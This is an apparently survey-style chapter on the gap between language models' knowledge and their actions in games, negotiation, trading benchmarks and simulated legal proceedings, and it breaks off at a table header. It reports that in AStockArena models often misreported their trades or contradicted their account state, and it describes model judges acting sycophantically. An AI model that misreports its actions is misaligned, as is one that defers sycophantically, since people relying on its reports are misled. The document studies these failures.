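To measure the belief-action gap, the researchers calculated the best response to the belief they had decoded from the model and compared its expected payoff with that of the model's own play. The best response had a higher expected payoff in about 95% of the A-or-B games. On a scale where random play scores 0 and the best response to the opponent's true strategy scores 100, Llama's own play scored 34, while the best response to its decoded belief would have scored about 97. Llama therefore had nearly all the information it needed when it chose its move.

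The 95% figure counts every gain, however small. A model's play here is a pair of probabilities, so a model that puts 90% on the better action still earns less than a player who always takes it. The figure therefore mainly shows that the decoded belief nearly always pointed to the better action. The score of 34 is a better indication of how much payoff was lost. The conclusion also held when the researchers replaced the probabilities with the model's single most likely action.

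Some of this loss occurs even when the model has no need to predict the opponent. The researchers drew the payoffs at random, and in half of all such games one action is better whatever the other player does. In the paper's example prompt, B earns the model 9.6 or 7.9 points, depending on the other player's move, while A earns 4.2 or 4.4. The model can choose B without predicting that move, so failing to choose it is an error in comparing the four payoffs.

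Some of the errors came from the letters used to label the actions. When the best action was A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9. When the best action was B, the probability was much lower and varied widely. The model still preferred the letter A when the researchers listed B first, so it was not simply choosing the first option.

They also tested whether the beliefs cause the moves. They added the probe's direction to the model's activations to make its internal state resemble one in which the opponent played differently, then checked whether the move changed as it would against such an opponent. In the A-or-B games, the move changed as expected in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. For gpt-oss in poker, the result was close to chance.

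*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists three possible explanations for a gap between knowing and doing: the model lacks the ability, it has the ability but doesn't use it unprompted, or it represents the right facts but doesn't connect them to its choice of action. The book describes the decisive test as an experiment of this kind run in the middle of a cooperative card game such as Hanabi. The weak steering effects fit the third explanation best, but, as Sobotka and colleagues acknowledge, the probe may capture only part of what the model relies on. Their payoff comparison doesn't depend on which interpretation is correct.

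The game's setup limits how far the result generalizes. The models had to answer with a single letter and no reasoning. The prompt also included a warning that players might adapt, although the opponent never did, so a model lost points if it reasonably hedged against a change of tactics.

Newer models did better. In games with two actions, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, again without written reasoning, came close to the best response to its own stated beliefs, and following those beliefs would have raised its payoff in only 8.5% of games. With three actions, the share rose to 28.1%. GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned in writing before they answered, mostly lost the preference for one letter. Their beliefs still drifted away from Bayes' rule, but more slowly. The payoff comparison included GPT-5.4 mini but neither of these two, so the 95% figure describes three open models answering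 without written reasoning and is not evidence about models that reason first.

### Knowing what the other side wants

Turning a belief into a move takes one calculation in the A-or-B game, but a negotiation takes many moves, and the other side responds to each. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Qwen3-235B, a large open model, bargain over a car. The buyer and seller had to agree on ten terms, including price, delivery date, model, warranty and trade-in value, and each had its own randomly drawn priorities. In some negotiations, the researchers gave one or both sides a ranked list of what the other wanted, with advice to use it by demanding something in return for whatever the other side needed and leaving that side just enough to accept.

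The models took in the list. Before its first offer, one informed buyer noted that the seller wanted a high price, a sedan and annual servicing but cared little about the down payment, so the buyer could push on that term. By the middle of the talks, more than 70% of informed buyers' statements about the seller's main priorities were correct.

The information did not help the side that had it. In the table below, a score of 0 means a deal no better than walking away, and 1 means the ideal deal. Each row covers 100 negotiations. The averages include only completed deals, except in the last two columns, which count failed negotiations as zeros.

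| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer | Seller | No deal | Buyer, with failures | Seller, with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% | 0.56 | 0.31 |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% | 0.63 | 0.36 |

When only the seller had the list, the buyer's deals improved and the seller's got slightly worse. The seller's drop of 0.044 could be due to chance, so the safe conclusion is that the seller gained nothing from knowing what the buyer wanted. The last two columns show that informed sellers failed to close 22% of their negotiations, and that counting these failures erases the buyer's gain and increases the seller's loss.

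To find out where the advantage went, Cosentino and colleagues looked at each turn in which a model moved its offer towards something it thought the other side wanted. A good negotiator would ask for something in return in the same offer. On average, the models gained nothing or lost ground on their own top priorities in these turns. When only one side had the list, that side usually made the worse trades. This measure misses any repayment the other side makes on its next turn, but the final scores show little sign of it. When the two sides wanted different versions of a feature, such as the interior or the warranty, the buyer got its choice in 63% to 91% of cases, depending on the feature. Sellers who gave way on the model or the interior did not get a noticeably higher price in return.

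In 123 deals over sedans, the final price closely followed the opening price and had little to do with how much either side cared about price.

The prompt also pressed both sides to reach agreement, which may have made the sellers more generous. This can't be the whole explanation, since the better-informed sellers reached fewer agreements. In a repeat of the study with DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, informing only the seller raised the buyer's score by 0.070 and lowered the seller's by 0.016. But the DeepSeek-R1 buyers conceded more readily than the Qwen3 buyers had.

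In all these negotiations, a model faced a copy of itself (mirror-play), so the results don't show how the same seller would act against a tougher bargainer.

### Preferring what worked before

A model can also correctly calculate which option is best and then choose another. Researchers at JKU Linz in Austria and Google DeepMind tested this with multi-armed bandits, a standard problem in which a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown average rewards. A player who settles too early on a decent option may never find the best one. The Decoder's *Large language models often struggle with decision-making* reports the results for Google's Gemma 2 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, which are small by present standards.

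With ten options and 50 turns, the smallest model tried about 40% of the options and the larger ones about 65%. Without written reasoning, the larger models tried 25%. The researchers also had the models apply a textbook rule called Upper Confidence Bound, which adds a bonus to each option's average reward and selects the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the player has tried less often. The models wrote down the correct option 87% of the time. In 58% of those cases, or about half of all cases, they then chose a different option, usually one that had given good rewards before.

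This is a belief-action gap in a setting without an opponent, which suggests that rivalry doesn't cause it. But a rival could make the gap more harmful, because a player who returns to whatever worked last time is easy to predict.

### Stating the belief before the move

The easiest repair is to make the model write down what others believe or want before it acts. Most of the evidence comes from tests of theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs and wishes to others. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) separated questions about what a character in a story knows from questions about what that character will do. In later tests on the same benchmark, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (Saxena, Janzen and Maaß, 2026) found that the small Llama 3.1 8B was right 99.4% of the time about mental states but 28.9% about behaviour. Its overall score of 51.5%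 doesn't show this gap. In the depot case, such a model would know that the residents have never seen the traffic study but would still expect them to quote from it. It would draw a wrong forecast from a correct belief before choosing any move.

Gu and colleagues report that leading models also often struggled to apply what they had inferred. Zhou, Madaan and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to explain this difficulty in *How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?*. GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2 followed characters' beliefs well but had trouble choosing a helpful action, mainly because no question told them which belief mattered. To address this, they proposed a prompt that leads the model to anticipate difficulties before it acts. *Agentic Large Language Models* similarly suggests that a model may use its knowledge of other minds only when the situation looks like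 a theory-of-mind problem. A model might therefore not use that knowledge in a planning hearing, which looks like a discussion of lorries.

A reminder can help when a model fails to consider the other side at all. In *Infusing Theory of Mind*, Hwang, Yin and colleagues (2025) had models write down the participants' mental states between turns of a conversation, and the models achieved their goals more often in Sotopia, a test built from simulated social encounters. They improved the results further by looking ahead at how the conversation might continue and training a model to produce the notes that proved most useful. *Bridging the Gap between Theory of Mind and Action in LLMs* proposes requiring a model to analyse the others before it decides.

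A reminder helps a model much less when the belief is already in its context. Sobotka and colleagues found that writing the decoded beliefs into the prompt changed the models' moves considerably and reduced their preference for the letter A, but did not reliably raise their payoffs. The car negotiators had written correct notes about the other side from the start.

Cosentino and colleagues also made both sides plan a trade before every offer by naming a concession, a demand in return, and the resulting package. Among fully informed pairs, failed negotiations rose from 13% to 20%, and the deals came no closer to the point where neither side could gain without the other losing. One exchange shows why. The buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance. The seller replied by offering free accessories in return for cutting the allowance to $5,000. Both proposals were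 sensible, but they conflicted over the allowance because the template made each side plan its own trade without planning for the other's reply.

However, Prolific, a company that recruits people for research, reports that GPT-5 outperformed human participants on a theory-of-mind test it worked on with academic and Google researchers. In this test, the model has to act, by influencing what others conclude, instead of answering questions about a story. A gap between knowing and acting is therefore not a fixed property of language models, and results from 2023 or from small open models are a poor guide to the strongest current ones. Doing well on this test is still different from getting a good price for a car.

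### Training on the task

The JKU Linz and Google DeepMind researchers tried to correct the greedy choices with 30,000 steps of reinforcement learning, in which Gemma 2 wrote out its reasoning before choosing. According to The Decoder, the smallest model explored 12% more options and made fewer mistakes after this training. At tic-tac-toe, its win rate against an opponent who moved at random rose from 15% to 75%. It could also draw against a strong search program, but only when the prompt listed the legal moves. Training without written reasoning helped very little, and giving the model more room to reason improved its results further.

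These gains are large, but a random opponent doesn't try to exploit weaknesses, and tic-tac-toe has few positions. The result shows that practice with rewards can connect a model's reasoning to its choices in a small game with fixed rules. Showing that the model generally acts on its reasoning would require a test in a different game. Practice may speed up one task without improving another, as in Anderson's example of the rule that could only dial Mary's number.

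Saxena and colleagues compared lighter repairs on four theory-of-mind benchmarks, using three models of 7 to 20 billion parameters. The repairs were a structured prompt, a prompt with solved examples similar to the question, and their own method, which used solved examples to adjust a small set of the model's weights just before the test. The best repair depended on the model and the task, but showing the examples often did better than adjusting the weights. It also doesn't require access to the model's weights. Both methods need solved examples of the right kind, however. A company in a new dispute has no solved examples of its rival's behavior in that dispute. Its closest substitute is a file of past disputes, which is reliable only while the rival keeps its habits.

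### Handing part of the work to a program

The simplest fix for greedy choice needed no training. The researchers made the model try every option once before choosing freely, and its results came close to the best possible. This fix requires repeated tries, as with a slot machine, so it wouldn't help the depot company, which can send its reply only once.

A program can also keep track of beliefs. *Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes a system that does this for Avalon, a game in which a few players secretly belong to an Evil team and try to sabotage the others' quests. The language model reads the conversation and makes a first guess about who is Evil. A factor graph, a network of uncertain facts linked by rules, then combines this guess with what has happened in the game.

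In a five-player game with two Evil players, a Good player considers the other four, Ann, Ben, Carl and Dana. Six pairs could be the Evil team, and each person is in three of them, so each is Evil with probability 50%. Ann and Ben go on a quest and it fails, which requires at least one Evil member. This rules out the pair of Carl and Dana and leaves five. If the player learns nothing more from the failure, Ann is in three of the remaining pairs and Carl in two, so their probabilities are now 60% and 40%. A program performs this update the same way in round 12 as in round 1, so it avoids the drift that Sobotka and colleagues measured, but a wrong first guess from the language model still enters the calculation.

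A calculator is the obvious tool for closing the belief-action gap. In the A-or-B games, a short program that used the belief decoded from Llama's activations to compare two expected payoffs would have closed almost the whole gap. Ordinary users can't decode activations, but they can ask a model for its estimate and calculate the best response to it. Best responses to stated beliefs also beat the open models' own play.

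Such a calculator is safe only against an opponent who doesn't change strategy. As long as the depot company expects mostly noise attacks, the calculator will recommend the noise survey every time, and a rival that notices can switch to attacking on traffic, as in the first section. A better tool would also calculate how the rival will respond to being predicted.

Both kinds of program work on a new game only after someone has described it. The belief tracker needs a list of the possible roles and what each role can do, and the calculator needs a payoff table. Avalon's rulebook supplies the roles, but in the depot case someone first has to notice that the residents' group is a player, which neither program can do.

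## Finance: from answering questions to trading against others

Finance allows a comparison of knowledge and action within one field. Researchers can give a model that passes the CFA exams a portfolio to manage, then measure the result in money, without needing anyone to grade it. Several groups have made this comparison since 2025 and concluded that strong exam results don't carry over to trading. Their data support a weaker conclusion, partly because luck has a large effect on returns and partly because the model's trades don't affect prices in most of these tests.

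### StockBench

*STOCKBENCH* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) gave 13 models $100,000 each in simulated cash to trade shares in 20 large US companies. It used real prices from 3 March to 30 June 2025, a period chosen to fall after the models' training data ended.

Each trading day has four steps. The model first receives the opening prices of all 20 stocks, its own holdings and recent actions, and up to five news articles per stock from the previous 48 hours. It then chooses some stocks to examine further and receives figures such as each company's market value, price-to-earnings ratio and dividend yield. Next, it decides whether to increase, reduce or hold each position. Finally, a program converts these decisions into numbers of shares at the opening price, and makes the model revise them if it has overspent.

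Chen and colleagues used three measures. Cumulative return is the percentage change in the portfolio's value from start to finish. Maximum drawdown is the largest percentage fall from an earlier peak. A portfolio that goes from $100,000 to $110,000 and then to $93,500 has a drawdown of 15%, although it has lost only 6.5% overall. The Sortino ratio divides the return by the downside deviation, which measures the typical size of the losses, so large gains don't count as risk.

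The baseline, buying equal amounts of all 20 stocks and holding them, earned 0.4% with a drawdown of 15.2%. Eight of the 13 models had a higher return and all 13 had a smaller drawdown, although Chen and colleagues write in their summary that most models struggled to beat the baseline. The best return was 2.5%, from a Qwen3 model, and GPT-5 earned 0.3%. The models' ranking also depended on the months chosen. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B came last in a falling market and first in a rising one.

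They gave the models no exam, so their argument that skill at answering questions need not carry over to trading relies on the models' reputation for doing well on other benchmarks. The closest thing to a direct comparison is between two versions of Qwen3-235B. The version trained to reason at length is stronger at mathematics and coding, but it earned about the same return as the other (2.5% against 2.4%) and had a larger drawdown. This comparison covers only one pair of models with three runs each. Returns for gpt-oss-120B varied between runs by more than three percentage points, which is larger than the gap between the best model and buy-and-hold.

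An earlier benchmark, InvestorBench, also had models trade on past prices. Chen and colleagues criticise it for limiting models to one stock at a time and for using data from before 2021, which the models may have memorised.

### TraderBench: both scores for the same models

*TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on static questions and on trading. The static part, which experts checked, has 18 tasks that require looking up company data with tools and nine calculation problems that supply all the information needed. The trading part has six tasks based on past cryptocurrency prices. The trading score combines the return, the share of winning trades, the drawdown and the Sharpe ratio, which is similar to the Sortino ratio but also counts upward swings as risk.

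Models trade on four versions of the price history. The first is clean, and the second has 2% random price noise and bursts of trading volume. The third adds false breakouts, in which the price seems to leave its usual range and then returns. The fourth contains false signals aimed at popular trading rules, such as buying when a short-term average price rises above a long-term one.

In the table below, the static score is the average of the two static sections. Both scores are out of 100.

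| Model | Static questions | Crypto trading |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 74.8 | 33.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 73.6 | 46.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 69.0 | 47.4 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 60.5 | 33.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 57.3 | 32.6 |
| GPT-4o | 56.4 | 44.9 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 54.1 | 46.8 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 53.7 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.2 | 32.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 43.8 | 33.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 41.8 | 32.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 39.0 | 51.7 |

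The correlation between the two columns is 0.09, close to zero. It rises to 0.43 without Gemma, which came last on the questions and first in trading. With only 12 models, the data are compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.6.

The trading scores are also hard to interpret. Seven models scored between 32 and about 34 on every version of the prices, and Yuan and colleagues suspect that they hardly traded or just bought and held. Gemma scored 62.7 on clean prices and 34.2 on noisy ones, so Yuan and colleagues call it the most exploitable model. Yet it scored 55.2 on the version designed to fool traders, and GPT-4o did better on that version than on clean prices. With one run per model and six tasks, chance could explain much of this.

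Yuan and colleagues also turned on extended reasoning in Qwen3-32B. Its data lookup score rose by 26 points and its trading score by 0.3. They conclude that reasoning does not help with trading, but Qwen3-32B was one of the seven models with flat scores. Reasoning didn't get this model to trade better than an inactive one, but it might still help a model that trades actively.

A separate section on options (contracts to buy or sell at a set price) is more like an exam than trading, and it shows a different weakness. Models scored 80 to 93 on calculating an option position's profit or loss. They scored only 18 to 53 on its "Greeks", which measure how its value responds to changes in price, time and volatility, even though they had a pricing tool. A model with this weakness could recommend a sensible hedge but get its size wrong.

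### Why a low correlation proves little

Noise in either test lowers the correlation between them. If reliability means the correlation between two repetitions of the same test, the standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of exam × reliability of trading score).

Suppose exam ability and trading ability have a true correlation of 0.8, the exam has a reliability of 0.9, and the trading score has a reliability of only 0.1 because it mostly reflects luck. The observed correlation will be about 0.24. It is this low mainly because the trading score is a poor measure of trading ability, but a researcher might wrongly conclude that knowledge hardly matters for trading.

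Question-answering scores can also be unreliable. When Yuan and colleagues had different language models grade the same GPT-5.2 answers to look-up questions, the score ranged from 49 to 78 depending on the grader. The trading score barely changed because it is calculated from the trading account.

### Separating skill from the market

A portfolio tends to rise with the market no matter who chose the stocks. Analysts therefore subtract the part of a return that comes from exposure to the market and to broad styles, such as a preference for growing companies or recent winners. They call the remainder alpha and treat it as a measure of skill at choosing stocks.

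Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (*From Knowing to Doing*, 2026) did this for ten leading models that traded Chinese stocks over the period from January 2024 to April 2026. They hid company names and dates because a model may remember what happened to the stocks. In a preliminary check, one model bought a stock as a "defensive blue-chip" when it could see the stock's code. It declined to trade in all 25 trials when given the same numbers without the code.

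Five of the ten models beat the index, which rose 36.9%. Qwen3.6-Plus had the highest return, at 85.3%. But after subtracting the effects of market and style, Claude Opus 4.7 had an alpha of 0.2% and the other nine models had negative alphas. Qwen's was −0.7%, so its stock picks within its preferred styles had added nothing.

Picking the right style may also take skill, but a trader who always favours volatile stocks will look skilled whenever those stocks do well. To show skill at choosing styles, a model would have to change its style at the right times across several different markets.

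*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six small and mid-size models in three US market periods: the crash and recovery of 2020, the decline of 2022 and the rise of 2026. The models completed 91 runs, and none had a statistically significant alpha. Wang also replaced each stock the models traded with a random one from the same sector on the same day. On average, the models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile of these random versions, where 50 means no skill.

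Two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average. In 2026 the best and worst models were 8.7 points apart, so one run of each isn't enough to rank most of them.

The typical standard error of alpha in these runs was 7.2 points a year, so an alpha had to be about 14 points, twice its standard error, to be significant. A trader with a real advantage of 3 points a year would need about (2 × 7.2 / 3)² ≈ 23 years to demonstrate it. One run without a significant alpha is therefore no evidence against skill. But the average alpha over all 91 runs was −2.3% a year, with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%, which makes a large advantage unlikely for these models.

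The models did have some procedural competence. When Wang added a rule to the prompt to hold 30% cash in uncertain markets, GPT-5.6 Luna cut its share in stocks by 30.3 percentage points. Without such a rule, the models handled the 2020 crash badly. On average they had 69% of their money in stocks at the peak, 14% at the bottom and 42% at the end of June, after most of the recovery. Investment textbooks warn against selling in a crash and buying back after prices have risen, and every model's training data ended after 2020. Still, selling would have been right if prices had kept falling, and this was only one crash.

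Beating the market is also a hard standard that most professionally managed funds fail to meet. These studies compared the models with indexes, simple rules or trained programs, not with human traders.

### Live contests

*Time Travel is Cheating* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing models on live markets, because no training data contain next week's prices. However, a live test can't be repeated under the same market conditions.

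The best-known live contest is Alpha Arena, run by the startup Nof1. In its first season, which ended in November 2025, six models started with $10,000 each. Qwen3 Max finished with $12,231, DeepSeek with $10,489, and the other four with less than $6,000, the lowest being GPT-5 with $4,126 (ForkLog, *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament*). ThinkAdvisor (2026) describes four further two-week contests in which eight models traded US technology stocks. Only six of the 32 results were profitable, and the models lost about a third of their capital overall. Bad luck alone probably does not explain so large a loss, although the results are not independent, because the models traded in the same markets. Nof1's founder said that models mistimed their trades, chose the wrong sizes and traded too often.

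In July 2026 the University of Hong Kong's business school published *Testing AI in the Real World*, a six-week trial in which ten models each had $100,000 to trade, mainly in currencies. Returns ranged from 9.9% for Qwen to −15.1% for DeepSeek, which had come second in Alpha Arena's first season. Qwen had won that season, though with a different version. If all ten models had been equally likely to win the Hong Kong trial, Qwen would have had a one in ten chance of winning again.

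HKU Business School reported that the models' trading ranking did not fully match its earlier tests of reasoning, and concluded that static benchmarks are no longer enough. The conclusion may be right, but six weeks of trading would probably have produced a mismatch anyway. DeepSeek also traded with relatively high leverage, or borrowed exposure, which magnifies gains and losses. Equally good traders can get different returns because they take different amounts of risk.

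The result may also depend on the harness, which is the software around the model. In live tests with five models, Qian, Peng and colleagues (2025) found that the harness affected results more than the choice of model did. An exam score and a trading score for "GPT-4o" may therefore describe two rather different systems.

Checking each trade reveals errors that a lucky profit would hide in the final balance. *AStockArena* (Liu, Lai et al., 2026) examined 1,070 points at which 13 models traded Chinese stocks in real time. At 73% of them, the model had reported the trade inaccurately, lacked evidence for it or contradicted the state of its account. Lack of evidence was the most common problem.

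### Who is on the other side

None of these tests has an opponent like the depot company's rival, who watches one particular player and plans against it.

| Test | Prices | Opponent |
|---|---|---|
| StockBench, InvestorBench, Zhu and colleagues | Past prices | None |
| Wang | Past prices, with higher costs for large orders | None |
| TraderBench | Past prices altered by a fixed script | None; the manipulation ignores what the model does |
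| Hong Kong trial, Alpha Arena | Live prices | Other traders, with little reason to target such small accounts |

*LiveMACE* (2026), another live test, uses simulated accounts, and the models' trades don't affect its prices. In the Alpha Arena contest where Grok 4.20 got its best result, models could see how their rivals were doing. But one model's profit did not come out of another's account, and models could not use the rankings to interfere with each other's trades.

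An opponent could exploit the models' trading habits. Wang found that the actively trading models tended to buy the stocks with the best news and sell those furthest below their high for the year. Suppose an agent holds a thinly traded stock and always sells when the price falls to $95. A rival who notices this borrows 1,000 shares and sells them at an average of $96, which pushes the price down to $95. The agent's sale then pushes it lower, and the rival buys the shares back at an average of $93, for a profit of $3,000 before costs. In a replay of past prices, the same habit costs the agent nothing extra and may look like careful risk control.

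Simulated vendors competing for the same customers can respond to one another in this way, as can people bargaining with a model that runs a shop.

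## Law: from exam answers to contested proceedings

Unlike most trading tests, a lawsuit involves an opponent who reads every document the other side files. Law also has professional exams that test knowledge of the rules and then require a piece of legal work, so researchers can compare how the same candidates do on both.

### One exam, two papers

Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, for example when a builder complains that a city wrongly rejected its bid. Candidates for the Chamber must be qualified lawyers with at least five years' experience. They answer 50 multiple-choice questions and then have two hours to write a judgment on a set case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad*, Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and Bielik, a small Polish model, take the 2025 exam after the human candidates had finished. The researchers did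 not know the questions in advance, kept to the time limits and submitted each model's first output. The official examining committee marked the judgments by its usual standards.

The marking scheme for the judgment gives 30 points for the legal provisions it relies on, 30 for the analysis of the facts, 20 for its construction, 10 for its logic and 10 for language. To pass, a candidate must score at least 50 points and make no fundamental error.

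| | Knowledge test | Provisions (30) | Facts (30) | Construction (20) | Logic (10) | Language (10) | Judgment total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | 0 | 5 | 18 | 7 | 7 | 37 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 40% | 0 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 7 | 30 |
| Bielik | 70% | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |

Claude's knowledge score is low because rate limits left it time for only 30 of the 50 questions, and it got 20 of those right. The committee had expected more than 90% because the models, unlike the human candidates, could search statutes, commentary and past rulings during the exam.

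All three models scored zero for legal provisions. The committee found citations of articles that do not exist and real articles applied to the wrong points. The case concerned a rule against supplementing the documents in a bid. Bielik confused this rule with the question of whether the bid met the contract's requirements, and GPT-4.1 ruled on an issue that was not in the case. GPT-4.1 had extracted facts such as dates, fees and the number of parties from 101 earlier cases with about 98% accuracy, so reading the file was not the difficulty.

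The zeros may partly reflect the researchers' harness, which instructed the models to build their reasoning from the provisions the appellant had cited, to prevent invented citations. The committee then criticised GPT-4.1 for relying only on citations from the case description. A judge has to look for the rule that neither side mentioned, which this instruction discouraged. Half marks for provisions would have brought GPT-4.1 to 52 points, but its fundamental errors would still have disqualified it. The result also rests on a single case, with one judgment from each model, and the models date from 2025.

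Karp and colleagues then gave GPT-4o the same criteria and the correct legal analysis, and had it mark the three judgments. It awarded them 88, 90 and 85 points, including 28 out of 30 for provisions each time. The human examiners had also thought the judgments looked sound at first, but changed their minds when they read them closely. A newer model might mark better than GPT-4o, but most of the tests below depend on a language model to mark at least some of the legal work.

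Nobody challenged the answers in this exam, so the gap it shows between answering questions about procurement law and applying that law to a case is one of procedural competence.

### Consultations and trials

In *Ready Jurist One* (2025), Jia, Yue and colleagues tested 17 models in six simulated scenarios from Chinese legal practice. In the two simplest, a member of the public consults the model, either with a list of questions or with a particular problem whose facts the model has to ask for. In the next two, the model interviews a client and drafts either a complaint or a defence to one. In the last two, it presides over a civil or a criminal trial. It must open the hearing, take evidence, hear the parties and give judgment, and name who speaks next at every turn. GPT-4o plays everyone else in the main experiments.

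The benchmark scores results by comparing the model's answers, documents and rulings with references, most of which come from real judgments. It also scores process by checking the format of documents, the trial steps completed, the reasoning and the statutes cited. The best model, Claude 3.7, averaged less than 60%.

GPT-4o answered 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly when the client supplied the topics, but only 56% when it had to find out the facts. In drafting, it scored 90% for the content of complaints and 85% for defences. In civil trials, it scored 87% for following the procedure, but only 29% for its rulings and 14% for the statutes it cited.

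Jia and colleagues conclude that models failed because they handled procedure and interaction badly, not because they lacked legal knowledge. GPT-4o's civil trials don't fit this conclusion well, since it completed most of the procedure and still ruled badly. In one case, a car burst a tyre in an unmarked hole in the road. The real court found the driver partly at fault for not taking enough care. GPT-4o conducted a mostly correct hearing but made a legal mistake in its ruling. It held the road maintenance company fully liable, citing general articles of the Civil Code and omitting the Supreme Court's more detailed guidance.

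DeepSeek-R1 fits their explanation better. It scored highest of any model on the yes-or-no questions (72.5%) but less than 1% for civil rulings. Its civil trials lasted 1.2 turns on average, compared with 37.6 for GPT-4o. A judge that delivers the whole trial in one speech fails the benchmark, and a trial can also stall if the judge doesn't name the next speaker. A harness that chose the speaker automatically might have raised R1's score considerably. As the test stood, though, R1's answers to legal questions did not indicate that it would be unable to run a hearing.

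Models trained for law had a similar problem. They match OpenAI's GPT models on older legal benchmarks, but one, LawLLM, scored 1% for following civil procedure. LawLLM is a small model, so its score may reflect a general weakness in long conversations more than a problem specific to court proceedings.

### How an early error reaches the trial

Each scenario in *Ready Jurist One* starts afresh from the facts of the real case. If a model drafts a bad complaint, the trial is unaffected because it uses the claims from the court record. *LEGALWORLD* (Zuo, Yue and colleagues, 2026) instead links the stages of a Chinese civil case, so a lawyer model's earlier work affects later stages. The stages are consultation, drafting, a first trial, appeal documents and a second trial. After each one, the lawyer model updates a file of facts, evidence and positions, then takes the file and the documents it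 has produced into the next stage.

Suppose a lender's lawyer files a complaint claiming repayment of a loan but forgets to claim interest. The opposing lawyer and the judge both read the complaint. If the lender's lawyer asks for interest at trial, the opponent can object that the request departs from the complaint. If the lender's lawyer doesn't ask, the judgment will probably cover only the loan, and the appeal starts from that judgment. A test that scored the complaint separately would deduct a few points for the omission, but in a contested proceeding it can affect everything that follows.

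The chain has less effect on missing facts. Some simulated clients withhold unfavourable details until their lawyer presses them, which should reward good questioning. But the environment gives the lawyer its side's facts and known evidence from the first stage, so a lawyer who asks poor questions may lose little.

Zuo and colleagues built the environment from 75,309 disputes with both a first judgment and an appeal judgment, and used 100 of them to compare six models. Each model played one side's lawyer, while Qwen3.5-Plus played the opposing lawyer, the clients and the judges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the work that could not be checked by simple matching. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models scored 0.60 to 0.68 for presenting the facts in their first written pleadings. At the first trial, they scored 0.46 to 0.61 for arguing from the evidence and 0.45 to 0.57 for legal reasoning.

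The model that was best at drafting was not the best at advocacy. Kimi-K2.5 scored 0.80 for identifying the parties correctly in its first pleading, against 0.53 for GPT-5.2, but GPT-5.2 led at arguing from the evidence, with 0.61 against 0.55. Zuo and colleagues conclude that courtroom advocacy is the hardest part of the work for current models. This is plausible, but drafting and advocacy are marked on different criteria, so a lower advocacy score does not necessarily mean worse work. The scores also rate what the lawyer said, not whether the client won. One of them rewards consistency with the written pleading, so a lawyer who sensibly abandoned a hopeless claim during the trial might lose marks.

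People with legal training rated the simulated proceedings about 9 out of 10 on average for following procedure. These ratings are good evidence that the hearings look right, but the Polish judgments also looked right, and the examiners found their faults only by reading them closely.

The researchers also tested whether a lawyer model could learn from experience. After a case, the model wrote a short rule for similar disputes, and the researchers gave it these rules in later runs. Its overall score rose by 4.2 points out of 100 on the cases the rules came from and by 2.3 points on other cases of the same kind. Some of the experience carried over to new cases, though the opponent was the same in both groups.

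### Judges who do not push back

An advocate's score means little if the judge accepts whatever the advocate says. Lawyers prepare for hard questioning in moot courts, which are practice hearings where colleagues or former judges act as the judges. In *AI-Assisted Moot Courts*, Zhang, Nadeem and colleagues (2026) examined whether models could play the justices in moot courts for the US Supreme Court. They gave each model the facts of a real case and the transcript of the hearing up to some point, and asked it to write a particular justice's next remark. The tests covered 62 cases argued in the first half of 2024. Some models could also search the case files and look up the justice's voting record.

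The researchers tested for sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with the person it is talking to, by replacing the advocate's last statement with one that should provoke any judge. In one version, the advocate breaks courtroom decorum. In another, the advocate makes political remarks that clash with the justice's known views. In the third, the advocate gives up the client's case and argues for the other side.

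Human readers often found the models' questions realistic, and the questions covered a large share of the legal issues that came up in the real hearings. But Zhang and colleagues found sycophancy and too little variety in the types of question. They would have missed both faults if they had only asked readers whether the questions sounded like a judge's.

The third version matters most for a contested case. In the depot dispute, the company's representative might concede in passing that the lorries are a problem. A real chair would ask whether the company now accepts the objection, but a sycophantic one would thank the representative and move on. An advocate tested only before a sycophantic chair could keep making such concessions without losing points. The moot-court study didn't test Qwen3.5-Plus, the judge in LegalWorld, so whether that model has the same weakness is an open question.

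Model judges also gain only a little from hearing both sides. In *Civil Court Simulation with Large Language Models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had models play the judge, plaintiff and defendant in 100 Chinese civil cases. They compared the resulting rulings with ones the same judge model wrote directly from the case facts, and Kimi-K2.5 scored each ruling for agreement with the real one. The hearing raised the average score from 5.11 to 5.19 when Kimi-K2.5 was the judge, from 4.68 to 5.03 for a DeepSeek model and from 4.98 to 5.31 for a GLM model. With Kimi-K2.5 as judge, most of the gain came from better decisions about who was liable and for how much of the damage.

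In a smaller experiment with 30 cases, Chen and colleagues changed only the model that summarised the hearing for the judge. With a weaker summariser, the score fell from 5.47 to 5.07. This drop was five times as large as the gain Kimi had made from having a hearing. An advocate in such a court could lose because the summary left out a winning argument.

### What the opposition consists of

| Study | Role of the tested model | Who argues against it | Who marks it |
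|---|---|---|---|
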